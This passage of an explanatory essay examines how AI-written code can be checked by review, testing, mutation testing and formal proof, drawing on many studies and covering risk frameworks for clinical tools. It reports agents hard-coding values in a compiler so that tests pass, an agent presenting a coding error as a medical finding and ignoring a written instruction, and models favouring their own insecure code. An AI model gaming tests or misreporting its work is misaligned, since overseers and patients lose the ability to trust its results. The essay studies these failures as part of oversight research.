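The share could also have fallen without the code improving. People at this company were reading less closely, so they may have noticed fewer faults, and they may have repaired others with new changes instead of reverts. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall, but the researchers couldn't tell whether these fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-written change, but they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature,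 so they were probably just busier.

The company sells customer-support software to businesses, which would presumably complain if it malfunctioned. Few taxpayers would complain about a bill calculated with last year's threshold, so revert rates would miss more faults in a tax program than they do here. He and colleagues read their results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but don't rule out a slower or less visible one.

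### How many changes does no person read?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found that 61.4% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in open-source projects got no review from a person or a machine. Many of the reviewed ones had only an AI reviewer. By their counts, a person took part in reviewing about 16% of the total.

Agents' and humans' pull requests were reviewed at similar rates. In projects that had both, 28.9% of the agents' and 34.5% of the humans' got no review. A person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' and 31% of the humans'. However, about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failed check, compared with under 2% on humans' pull requests.

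Practice also seems to be changing quickly. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looked only at merged pull requests in a sample of public projects. The share of agents' merged work that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, which is about the rate for human work. At the company with the mandate, human review became rarer instead. The difference may be partly because volunteers who maintain a public project have no output target.

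Agents' pull requests get more independent review than human ones if the developer who set the agent to work counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. That developer was the only person who examined the code in 40.1% of agents' pull requests. The matching figure for human pull requests was 21.5%. An untrained operator is in the same position as that developer, but can't read the code.

People can take longer to review AI-written code than human code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that Zhong and colleagues analysed 278,790 review conversations and found 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code. At the company with the mandate, the number of rounds didn't change, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. Extra rounds could mean that reviewers found more faults, or just that they needed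 more explanation.

The 239 practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues surveyed didn't reject AI-written changes on principle, but they cared a great deal about explanation. They wanted a stated reason for the change, a limited scope, evidence of testing beyond the automatic checks, and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code. Someone who used AI to make their own dose calculator could explain why they wanted it, but couldn't answer questions about a particular line of code.

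### How many bugs do model reviewers find?

The best measurements come from a benchmark of 1,000 past changes to 98 open-source projects, where each change contained a bug that people later confirmed. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, asked agents to review each change without telling them it had a bug. In its five most important comments on each change, Claude Opus 5 identified 71.9% of the bugs, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, identified 47.7%.

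The agents' performance fell by up to 25.5% on 800 changes from two large private code collections, where bugs were less often visible in the diff. Agents generally did much better on visible bugs than on those that required knowledge from elsewhere. The $11,000 threshold would be one of the harder bugs to catch, because the evidence against it is in an IRS publication.

Across the six strongest models, 95.6% of reviews by AI agents inspected the faulty file, but only 56.2% identified the bug. Some of the failures came from accepting what the code's author had written. In one change to Selenium, a tool for automating web browsers, the code didn't match its comment and description, and every model accepted the faulty line. In another case, Opus 5 used a faulty line as its standard for judging the rest of the file.

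These reviewers mostly read and searched, and spent only about 8% of their steps running code, though they can run more. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, review one another's programs, and the reviewers' own tests ran in 94% to 98% of reviews. But a test would expose the wrong tax threshold only if the reviewer knew the correct threshold.

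Yang and colleagues also report that people and the best agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. Nobody measured this by having them work together. Half of the benchmark's bugs are there because a human reviewer caught them, so people score 50% by design, and the agent found 64.2% of the other half:

0.50 + 0.50 × 0.642 ≈ 0.821

The benchmark also contains no bugs that everybody has missed, which are likely to include silent failures. In a controlled experiment that the paper cites, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and they saved no time.

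### False alarms and misleading cues

Detection rates mean little without a count of false alarms, because a reviewer that objected to every line would catch every bug. Yang and colleagues didn't measure false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per review, and each change had only one known bug, but the other comments can't all be assumed to be false alarms because some may have been right.

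Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, counted false alarms. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean, and Song planted five errors in each. Only 21% to 35% of the reviewers' findings matched a planted error, depending on the set-up. Treating the rest as false alarms overstates their number, because reviewers got no credit for finding real errors that Song had not planted.

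Across four of the set-ups, reviewers caught 35% to 58% of factual errors but only 14% to 21% of missing functions. A program's failure to check a child's weight against their age would probably count as a missing function.

Asking a model for a more detailed review can lead to more false alarms. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, a correct and a faulty solution to each of more than 700 programming tasks. The models often rejected correct code, and did so more when the prompt also asked them to explain the problem and fix it. An untrained operator would naturally type a prompt like this, such as "Check this and fix any mistakes". If the model then breaks a correct dose formula while trying to fix it, the operator has no way to tell.

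Details unrelated to the code can also change a model's verdict. Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, had models choose the better of two answers to a coding task. When the researchers added distracting material to the prompt, a GPT model's accuracy at comparing tests fell from 77.5% to 62.5%, although the tests were the same. Guessing would score about 50%. The other models in the study were small, and nobody has shown that the newest ones are as easy to distract.

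### Can a model check its own code?

The easiest review is to ask the model that wrote the program whether it is correct. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on this kind of judgment. The models rated code changes as more correct when the changes appeared to be their own, and approved more of the insecure ones. The effect on approvals was strongest when the code came from an earlier turn in the same conversation, where an untrained operator would ask for a check.

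Models may not favour their own code when they aren't told who wrote it. In *Style, Not Self* (2026), Claude Haiku chose its own solution over one by DeepSeek 75% of the time. But other models judging the same pairs also chose Haiku's solution more than 60% of the time, and much of Haiku's preference was for code that came with a written explanation. Once the researchers removed differences in style, Haiku no longer favoured its own code. Preferring well-documented code is still a weakness in a reviewer if the documentation is wrong.

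In Song's experiment, having Claude review its own work in a new conversation barely helped. It scored 28.6% in a new conversation and 27.1% in the one where it had written the material, on a measure that combines errors found with false alarms. The difference could be due to chance.

Two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors between them, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4, a different developer's model, found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from mixing developers. The 56.7% comes from the most favourable run, and even then the pair missed 65 of the 150 errors. On the pieces of code, Claude scored higher on its own work than any of the outside models did. Song didn't test models closely related to the one that wrote the work, such as a smaller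 Claude model.

The evidence that a model repeats its own mistakes is more direct. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to analyse the same patient data in separate sessions. In seven of nine runs that started from a general aim, the code left out the same 184 eyes because it used a strict comparison (such as "more than" instead of "at least") to decide which to include. Someone who ran the analysis three times and got the same answer could therefore have wrongly concluded that it was correct.

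### What expert code reading caught

The data came from a published study of 12 years of treatment for wet macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision, in 7,802 eyes at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. Wu and colleagues could therefore compare the agent's work with a correct analysis. The agent wrote and ran analysis code in 18 sessions, 17 of which produced results.

One of the study's questions was how long patients keep good eyesight once they have it. The usual measure is a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly something happens in different groups. Here a ratio above 1 would mean losing good eyesight sooner. In one session, the agent's code produced a ratio on the wrong side of 1, and the agent reported in its summary that patients who started with better eyesight kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this paradoxical but treated it as a finding about patients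 instead of a likely mistake in the code.

The same session had another fault that made the analysis look better. The agent had switched programming languages and cut the patients' records into too many time intervals, producing 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949. Concordance measures how well an analysis ranks patients by risk, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The fault raised it from 0.749 to 0.867, so someone who looked only at the results would have trusted this session more than the correct ones.

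Wu and colleagues conclude that nobody could detect such errors without expert review of the code. That seems slightly too strong for the reversed result, because an eye doctor would probably doubt that better eyesight is bad for patients, and the paper recommends this kind of check. The conclusion is much more convincing for the 184 missing eyes, because leaving them out hardly changed the estimated time to reach good vision. That estimate was about two years in every completed session, so even an eye doctor would have seen nothing odd.

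Reading the agent's plan wouldn't have been enough either. In nine sessions the researchers gave the agent a detailed written plan, with an instruction to leave the number of injections out of a formula and an explanation of why. The agent's code included the number anyway. In several sessions the error noticeably changed the main result, and it was visible only in the formula. When the researchers later asked for specific statistical checks, the agent ran them successfully in 17 of 18 sessions, but somebody had to know which checks to request.

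This was a small study of one model and one dataset, and the reviewers could compare each session's numbers with published ones, which most reviewers can't do. Where the numbers differed, a researcher with six years' experience of clinical data analysis read the code, and the person who had done the original analysis confirmed the findings. With new data, there would be no published numbers to show where to look, so the reviewer would have to check every line.

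## What can testing and proof establish?

An untrained operator can test a program without being able to read it, because a tester only has to notice a wrong answer, while a code reviewer has to notice a faulty line. A proof can cover every input, including ones nobody would think to try. Both testing and proof require somebody to know first what the right answer would be.

### How many tests are enough?

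Suppose a dose calculator gives a wrong result in a fraction p of its uses. The chance that one randomly chosen test comes out right is 1 − p, and the chance that n independent tests all come out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If that chance is tiny and the program passes all n tests anyway, the tester can reasonably conclude that the failure rate is below p. Testers usually take "tiny" to mean 5%, a threshold that statisticians write as α. They therefore need enough tests that

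(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

When p is small, the logarithm of 1 − p is very close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

n ≈ ln(1/α) ÷ p

With α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is about 3. To claim with 95% confidence that the calculator fails in fewer than 1 in 10,000 uses, a tester needs about 3 ÷ 0.0001 = 30,000 tests without a failure.

| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free tests needed | Wrong results the claim still allows in a million uses |
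|---|---|---|
| Under 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 1 |

A hospital group that used the calculator a million times a year could therefore get 100 wrong doses a year from a program that had passed 30,000 tests. People who test by hand run far fewer tests than that. A doctor who checks ten prednisone schedules and finds them all correct can rule out only failure rates above about 26%, because a program with that failure rate would still get all ten right about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

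A tester can't discard a failed test. If one test fails, supporting the same claim takes about 47,000 tests instead of 30,000. Repairing the fault changes the program, so the tester must restart the count from zero.

### What the formula assumes

The tests have to resemble real use. The medication tracker described earlier allows a dose an hour early on the night the clocks go forward. If the tests use dose times spread evenly over a year, about 1 in 1,460 covers the clock change (six hours out of 8,760), so a tester would need about 4,400 tests for a 95% chance of triggering the fault. If every test uses today's date, all 30,000 will probably pass.

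A failure rate is also an average over all uses, so it can be low even if a fault gives one patient in 10,000 the wrong dose every time.

The formula also assumes a reliable test oracle, meaning a source of correct answers to check all 30,000 results against. At two minutes a dose, a pharmacist would need 1,000 hours to work out those answers. If the pharmacist gets tired and notices only half of the wrong doses, 30,000 tests with no errors found support a claim of at most 1 wrong dose in 5,000, not 1 in 10,000.

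Automated tools avoid the need for an oracle by looking for failures such as crashes. But Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that logic bugs, where software breaks the implicit rules about how it should work, rarely cause such failures. Most of the wrong doses, tax bills and credit flags in the earlier examples come from logic bugs. Anthropic's researchers tried four ways of having language models look for these bugs and found that the simplest worked best.

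The last assumption is that the code stays the same, which is a poor fit for model-written code. In ordinary maintenance, a programmer changes a few lines, and a colleague can see from the diff that the dose formula is untouched. A coding agent asked for larger buttons may rewrite the whole file. An operator who can't read the diff can't tell whether the formula changed, so the results of the 30,000 tests may not apply to the new version. If the operator asks for a new version every week, evidence of reliability doesn't accumulate from one version to the next.

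Storing the tests with their correct answers helps, because a computer can rerun them all in seconds. But they stop being a random sample once an agent has seen them and edited the code until they pass. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) gives an extreme example. Anthropic's agents built a C compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, and put fixed values in it to satisfy its tests. Each new version therefore needs new random inputs, and somebody has to know the correct answers for those too.

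### Targets that testing can't reach

For the most critical systems on airliners, engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same formula, showing this would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli concluded that statistical methods can't establish reliability at this level. They also found that reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers repair faults, don't remove the need for excessive testing.

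Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They found that someone with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run for some time without failing, should give it about an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 30,000 correct doses, then, the chance that the next 30,000 will all be correct is about 50%. Better odds require good evidence from before the test, such as a record of how carefully people built the program. For a target like the airliners', that earlier evidence would have to be so strong that the test would hardly matter.

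Littlewood writes in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that the levels of reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds are "relatively modest". A modest level may be enough for many calculators, particularly if a person will catch the worst errors. A computer can easily run 30,000 tests, but it is hard to get 30,000 correct answers to check the results against.

### Tests from the model that wrote the code

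An untrained operator will usually ask the coding agent to write the tests as well. If the agent has misunderstood the dosing rule, its tests will probably repeat the mistake, as the tests for Ahmed's fluid calculator did.

*VIBEPASS* (Bansal, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of how well models test code. It uses 173 programs that models wrote for competition problems, each of which passed at least 10% of the official tests but had a subtle fault. Twelve models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, had to write a test that exposed the fault, giving both an input and the correct output for it.

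Even when the researchers told the models that a fault existed, only 61% of the tests exposed it. The rate ranged from 26% for the worst model to 80% for the best, Opus 4.6. The models had more trouble choosing an input than working out the correct output. Nearly nine in ten of their inputs were valid, but the faulty program handled many of them correctly. When the models first had to decide whether the program was faulty, they recognised the fault and exposed it in only 50% of cases.

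When the researchers told a model that a program was faulty, its tests exposed the fault 71% of the time if it had already recognised this, and 34% of the time if it had judged the program correct. A model that has misread a program therefore usually fails to write a test that exposes the fault, even after being told that there is one.

Poor tests can also make repairs worse. On average, models fixed the fault in 58.6% of attempts without tests and in 51.8% when they first wrote their own tests.

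These models date from early 2026 or before, and most of the problems were hard. But every problem came with a precise statement of what the program had to do. An operator who types "make a dose calculator" leaves much more open to misinterpretation.

### Would a second program help?

Another way to get an oracle with little effort is to have a second model write the calculator separately and compare the two programs' answers. If each program is wrong once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both are wrong together once in a million uses. But if the second program also fails on half of the inputs where the first fails, both are wrong together once in 2,000 uses.

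John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption on human programmers in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Working separately, students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

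Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more inputs. Six versions never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. If the versions had failed independently, two or more should have failed on the same input about 130 times. This happened 1,255 times, and eight versions failed together on two of the inputs. Some parts of the problem, such as awkward cases in the geometry, were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to each other got the same parts wrong.

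Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could be large enough to show that separately written versions of a program fail independently at the low failure rates expected of very reliable systems. They also found the informal arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

Models may well share more errors than students do, because they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made them. The 60% figure doesn't carry over to dose calculators, because these were not programming tasks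 and some agreement is inevitable when a question has only a few possible answers. But it is a reason not to multiply two models' failure rates together to estimate how often both will fail.

Comparing two programs still exposes every failure they don't share, and it takes little effort, but it can't show that an answer they agree on is right. A worked example from a tax authority or a drug label is better evidence than a second model's program, because its author did not work from the operator's prompt and so can't have misread it.

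### Mutation testing

A program can pass all its tests because the tests hardly check anything. Mutation testing measures how well the tests detect faults by adding small faults to copies of the code, called mutants, and running the tests on each one. A mutant is caught if at least one test fails, and the mutation score is the share of mutants caught.

Suppose the agent has written two tests for the invented drug from earlier, whose dose is the smaller of 15 mg per kilogram and 1,000 mg. The tests expect 150 mg for a 10 kg child and 300 mg for a 20 kg child.

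| Deliberate fault | Result for 10 kg | Result for 20 kg | Do the tests catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use 16 mg per kg instead of 15 | 160 mg | 320 mg | Yes |
| Take the larger number, not the smaller | 1,000 mg | 1,000 mg | Yes |
| Set the maximum at 1,100 mg | 150 mg | 300 mg | No |
| Remove the maximum | 150 mg | 300 mg | No |

The tests caught two of the four mutants, and the two they missed show that neither test checks the maximum dose. A third test, with an expected result of 1,000 mg for an 80 kg adult, catches both, because those mutants return 1,100 mg and 1,200 mg. An agent can do all of this without help, and the operator can see, without reading code, that the first two tests missed half the faults.

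A perfect score is much less informative than a poor one. Every mutant is a change to existing code, so none represents a check that the model left out. The three tests score four out of four on a calculator that never compares a child's weight with their age. They would get the same score if the correct dose were 10 mg per kilogram but the model had written 15 in both the program and the tests.

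Some mutants can't be caught by any test. If the code reduces any dose above 1,000 mg to 1,000 mg, replacing "above" with "at or above" doesn't change any result. Someone who can read the code has to recognise that this mutant is harmless.

### Proving that no dose exceeds the maximum

Formal verification replaces a list of test cases with a statement about every possible input. For the same drug, such a statement could be that no weight produces a dose above 1,000 mg. In Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, it takes one line:

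`theorem dose_le_max (w : ℝ) : min (15 * w) 1000 ≤ 1000 := min_le_right _ _`

Everything before the `:=` is the specification, which is the claim that for any number w, the smaller of 15w and 1,000 is at most 1,000. The rest is the proof, which uses the fact in Lean's library that the smaller of two numbers never exceeds the second. A small program called the proof checker confirms that the fact applies. The proof covers every weight without anyone having to try one, and no number of tests could cover them all.

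A program with the pounds-for-kilograms error satisfies this theorem because the resulting 660 mg is below the maximum. A program that returns 1,000 mg for every newborn also satisfies it, as does one that returns −75 mg for a weight of −5.

A stronger specification would require the dose to equal the smaller of 15w and 1,000. This rules out the program for newborns but still allows the pounds error. To exclude that error, the specification must include the age check described earlier, for example by requiring the program to return no dose if the weight is more than one and a half times what is typical for the child's age. Each of these proofs is easy once someone has thought of the rule, which is the difficult part.

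The theorem also applies only to the mathematical formula, not to the program that implements it. In the formula, the weight w is always a number, but a Python program that imports patients from a spreadsheet may store a blank weight as NaN, a special value meaning "not a number". Python's `min` function can then return NaN instead of 1,000, so the program breaks a rule that the formula provably obeys. In this case the screen would show "nan mg", and somebody would notice the error.

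### Proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, cost was the main objection to proving anything about ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported a project with the verification company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, and Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) reported that it produced 180 million lines of proof.

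The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs fuzz tests. A fuzz test runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether any of them make it crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each existing test into a statement about the compiled program, the form that a processor runs. The statement is that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and the Rocq proof system's checker accepted or rejected them.

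The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a fuzz test calls a library (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). They don't show that the libraries have no other bugs. They assume a single-threaded program, a fixed amount of memory, and a mathematical model of Linux running on a RISC-V processor. Most laptops and phones use other processors, so they run different compiled versions of the libraries. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes a comparable proof for a program compiled for x86, the type of processor in most desktop computers. In that project, experts guided the models.

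Claude patched bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply only to the patched code. It also couldn't prove some targets. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a report in Russian, reports hundreds of bugs that earlier fuzzing had missed. One of them let certain inputs overrun a memory buffer in the widely used library libexpat.

Anthropic contrasts this with seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls everything else on a computer), whose verification took 20 person-years. The library proofs did take less effort, but the two projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows functional correctness, meaning that the code does exactly what its specification says for every input, while the library proofs mostly show that programs don't crash. The seL4 team also says that about nine of the 20 person-years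 went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

A proof that a program never crashes would catch none of the main errors described in the earlier sections. The calculator that returns 660 mg, the tax program that uses last year's threshold and the lender's program that flags the wrong Ana Silva all exit normally.

Two other results come closer to what such programs need. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a tool for compressing data, follows its published standard. In November, Google DeepMind proved that code from the messaging app Signal has several of the security properties its designers intended. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 6.5 million lines. They rest on about 26,000 unproved lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and a description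 of the processor. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) adds that the proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging, not all of Signal's library.

Reading 26,000 lines is far easier than reading 6.5 million, but 26,000 lines is still about three times the length of the median vibe-coded app in the audit by Deng and colleagues. Both zlib and Signal also had written standards before anyone tried to prove anything about them, while a home-made dose calculator has only a prompt.

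### Writing the law as code

Tax and benefit software is unusual because the law already sets out its rules in detail. *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko, 2021) introduced a language for turning legal text into code. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with a few lines of code after each paragraph. A lawyer and a programmer can go through the file together, and when the law changes, they can see which code belongs to the changed paragraph.

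Catala also follows the way lawyers write rules, with a general rule first and exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their income. A later paragraph raises this to $500,000 for some couples who file together. In most languages, a programmer has to merge the two into a single chain of conditions, often in a very different order from the text. In Catala, the programmer writes the $250,000 limit beside its own paragraph and the $500,000 limit beside the later one, marked as an exception.

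If two exceptions apply to the same person and the code gives neither priority, a Catala program stops with an error instead of choosing one. Somebody will then notice a failure that might otherwise have been silent.

Catala's developers proved that the main steps in translating a Catala program into ordinary code preserve the program's meaning. They also wrote the rules for French family benefits in Catala and found a bug in the government's official software.

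None of this settles what an ambiguous law means. Somebody still has to choose between the two readings of the Korean rule on company size, though in Catala that choice would appear next to the ambiguous sentence. Somebody also has to add to the file any amount that appears only in a yearly notice, such as the $11,600 threshold. Catala could make the biggest difference by letting more people check the code, because a tax adviser who can't follow a Python program has a fair chance of following one that is half statute.

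### Do cheap proofs solve the problem or move it?

Models make things up, but Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this hardly matters in a proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, argues in his February 2026 essay that tests give confidence while a proof covers every input, and that AI is making proofs much easier to produce. His main example is a version of the compression library zlib that Claude wrote in Lean with little human help. Claude proved that compressing any data under one gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. De Moura also argues that proof exposes mistakes that tests can't detect because they share a wrong assumption with the code. Anyone who wants a proof has to state that assumption,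 and the proof will fail if it is wrong.

He doesn't claim that this alone makes software correct. He expects writing specifications to become engineers' main work, and thinks it is usually easier than writing a fast program. As a shortcut, he suggests writing a slow, simple program that is obviously right and having the AI prove that the fast one always gives the same answers.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree that proofs have become easy to produce but think that AI models are still bad at the rest of the job. A checked proof does not show whether the mathematical model matches the real code, or whether the specification matches what people want. They describe a test in which researchers asked Claude for a formal description of how the database Etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude returned something very close to the appendix of a well-known paper on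 the method, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored near 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the code.

Specifications have similar problems. In another study they cite, an agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Lean accepted 89.5% of its statements, but only 60.5% meant the same as the original. In a third study, a model had to translate the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the right answer is 45). The model added the condition that x is a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so no case could make the translated statement false, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

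Both sides have a professional interest in their positions. De Moura leads the development of Lean, and Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which supplies the expertise they say is still necessary. But neither side disputes that a proof shows only that software meets its specification, which may itself be wrong.

Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, worries about the number of proofs. When proofs took a lot of work, other researchers examined what the proofs of the few verified programs really established, and those programs still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI may since have multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software a thousandfold, which is too much for anyone to examine in full. *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* (Gavran, 2026) revisits a similar objection from the late 1970s. Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis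 argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because colleagues read, discuss and use it, and that nobody would do this with long, dull proofs about programs. Keles wants people to stop calling software "verified" and instead name the properties they have proved.

Proof checkers also have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a bogus proof of the theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. De Moura's remedy is to run each proof through several checkers written by different people. For a dose calculator, a bug in the checker is a minor worry compared with an error in the specification.

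Theorem has proposed a way around the specification problem for some tasks. In its *lf-lean*, people write one general rule, and software uses it to produce the specification for each job. The company used this to translate proofs from Rocq to Lean, where a translation is correct if it means the same as the original. The approach should suit a clinic that wants to turn an old dosing spreadsheet into an app, since the spreadsheet can serve as the specification. However, the app would reproduce any mistake in the spreadsheet.

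De Moura's claim that proof exposes wrong assumptions holds when the specification and the code come from different sources. If a model writes both from the prompt "15 mg per kg, maximum 1,000 mg", they will agree and the proof will succeed, regardless of what the prompt left out. A specification is much shorter than a program, and a pharmacist could read one in plain English, but people often overlook what is missing from plain-language descriptions, as the marketing professionals in Virk and Liu's experiment did.

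The medication tracker is a better candidate for proof. Any patient can check the requirement that at least six hours pass between any two doses the app allows. A program that subtracts clock times violates this requirement on the night the clocks go forward, but a proof would catch the fault only if its model of time includes clock changes, because the program passes if the model treats every day as 24 hours long.

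## What should be in place before deployment?

The evidence a program needs should rise with the harm it could do, a principle regulators already apply to medical devices, aircraft and banks. For example, a proof that a medication tracker always leaves six hours between doses would be excessive for a vitamin reminder app but nowhere near enough for an app that calculates insulin. But somebody has to judge the possible harm before anyone uses the program, and an untrained operator is in a poor position to do that.

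### Sorting tools by risk

In July 2026, Alqheedan and Alzughaibi published VIBE-HI, a framework for sorting the software that clinicians build with AI models. A clinician answers four questions about a planned tool.

| Question | Lower-risk answer | Higher-risk answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does it handle protected health information? | No: Green or Yellow | Yes: at least Orange |
| Does its output inform a treatment decision? | No: Green or Yellow | Yes: Orange or Red |
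| Can the clinician verify the output independently? | Yes: a lower tier | No, they act on it unverified: Red |
| How far does it reach? | One person: Green | An institution: at least Yellow |

The worst answer decides the tier, so a tool with one user and no patient data is still Red if that user acts on its output without checking it. Alqheedan and Alzughaibi chose this rule because they think too little control over a clinical tool is worse than too much. The tier then limits what the clinician may do.

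| Tier | Example | The clinician's role | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A personal study aid | Builds a prototype alone | A log of the prompts, basic security |
| Yellow | A department's dashboard without patient data | Builds it, with peer review | Scans for security holes and unsafe components |
| Orange | A tool that handles patient data | Builds it with an engineering partner | Formal testing, a named clinical owner and a named engineering owner |
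| Red | Software that informs treatment | Describes the requirements only | Engineers write and validate the code, and the institution signs it off |

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi call the underlying danger "comprehension abdication". The maker leaves the understanding of a program to the model, and so can't explain the program, foresee how it will fail or reliably change it. Every programmer relies on some unread code, such as the operating system, but ordinarily understands the program they are writing, whereas in vibe coding the maker hasn't read the program itself.

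That describes the untrained operator well. It is harder to accept the further claim that such an operator is no longer responsible for what their code does because they lack the knowledge to take responsibility. A doctor who gives colleagues a calculator that nobody understands has still taken on a duty, even though they can't carry it out.

The framework also measures the share of the code that the owner can explain, and this share must be high even for a Green tool. An untrained operator can explain none of the code, so on a strict reading they couldn't build even a study aid.

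### Where does a medication tracker belong?

A tracker that only records doses on its maker's own phone is probably Green, because it isn't used to make treatment decisions and US privacy law generally doesn't cover records that people keep about themselves.

If the maker then adds a line that tells them when they may take two more tablets, the tracker's output informs a treatment decision, so the tracker is at least Orange. It may stay Orange if the maker still checks the label and the clock each time. But people use a tracker so that they don't have to check, which makes it Red. Only engineers may write the code for a Red tool, and an institution has to approve it. Someone building an app for their own painkillers has no engineers or institution to turn to, and will presumably build it without them.

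The framework is meant for clinicians in institutions, so a patient's tracker is a slightly unfair test. But it also has a gap that would matter in a hospital, because none of its four questions covers how badly a wrong answer could hurt somebody. An app that times hay fever tablets and one that calculates insulin doses are both rated Red if their users don't check the output.

Alqheedan and Alzughaibi describe VIBE-HI as conceptual and unvalidated. They built it from existing research and applied it to four cases, one of them hypothetical. It is unknown whether two people would put the same tool in the same tier. The authors themselves class a formula for laser eye surgery as Orange in one place and on the border with Red in another. VIBE-HI seems useful for quickly finding tools that need a closer look, but too coarse a basis for deciding what to do with them.

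### What established standards ask for

IEC 62304, the international standard for developing medical device software, instead classifies software by the injury its failure could cause. Software is Class A if a failure can't injure anybody, Class B if it could cause a non-serious injury, and Class C if it could cause death or serious injury. When assigning a class, makers must assume the software will fail, because nobody can reliably estimate the chance. Safeguards outside the software, such as a pharmacist who checks every dose, can lower the class. The hay fever app would probably be Class B at most, and the insulin calculator Class C.

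All three classes need written requirements and tests of the finished system. Class B adds a documented overall design and tests of the separate parts, and Class C adds a detailed design for each part. *Vibe Coding in Medical Devices*, a blog post by BioT, which sells software for connected medical devices, says that AI-generated code never replaces these design documents and that makers should keep a table linking each requirement to its tests.

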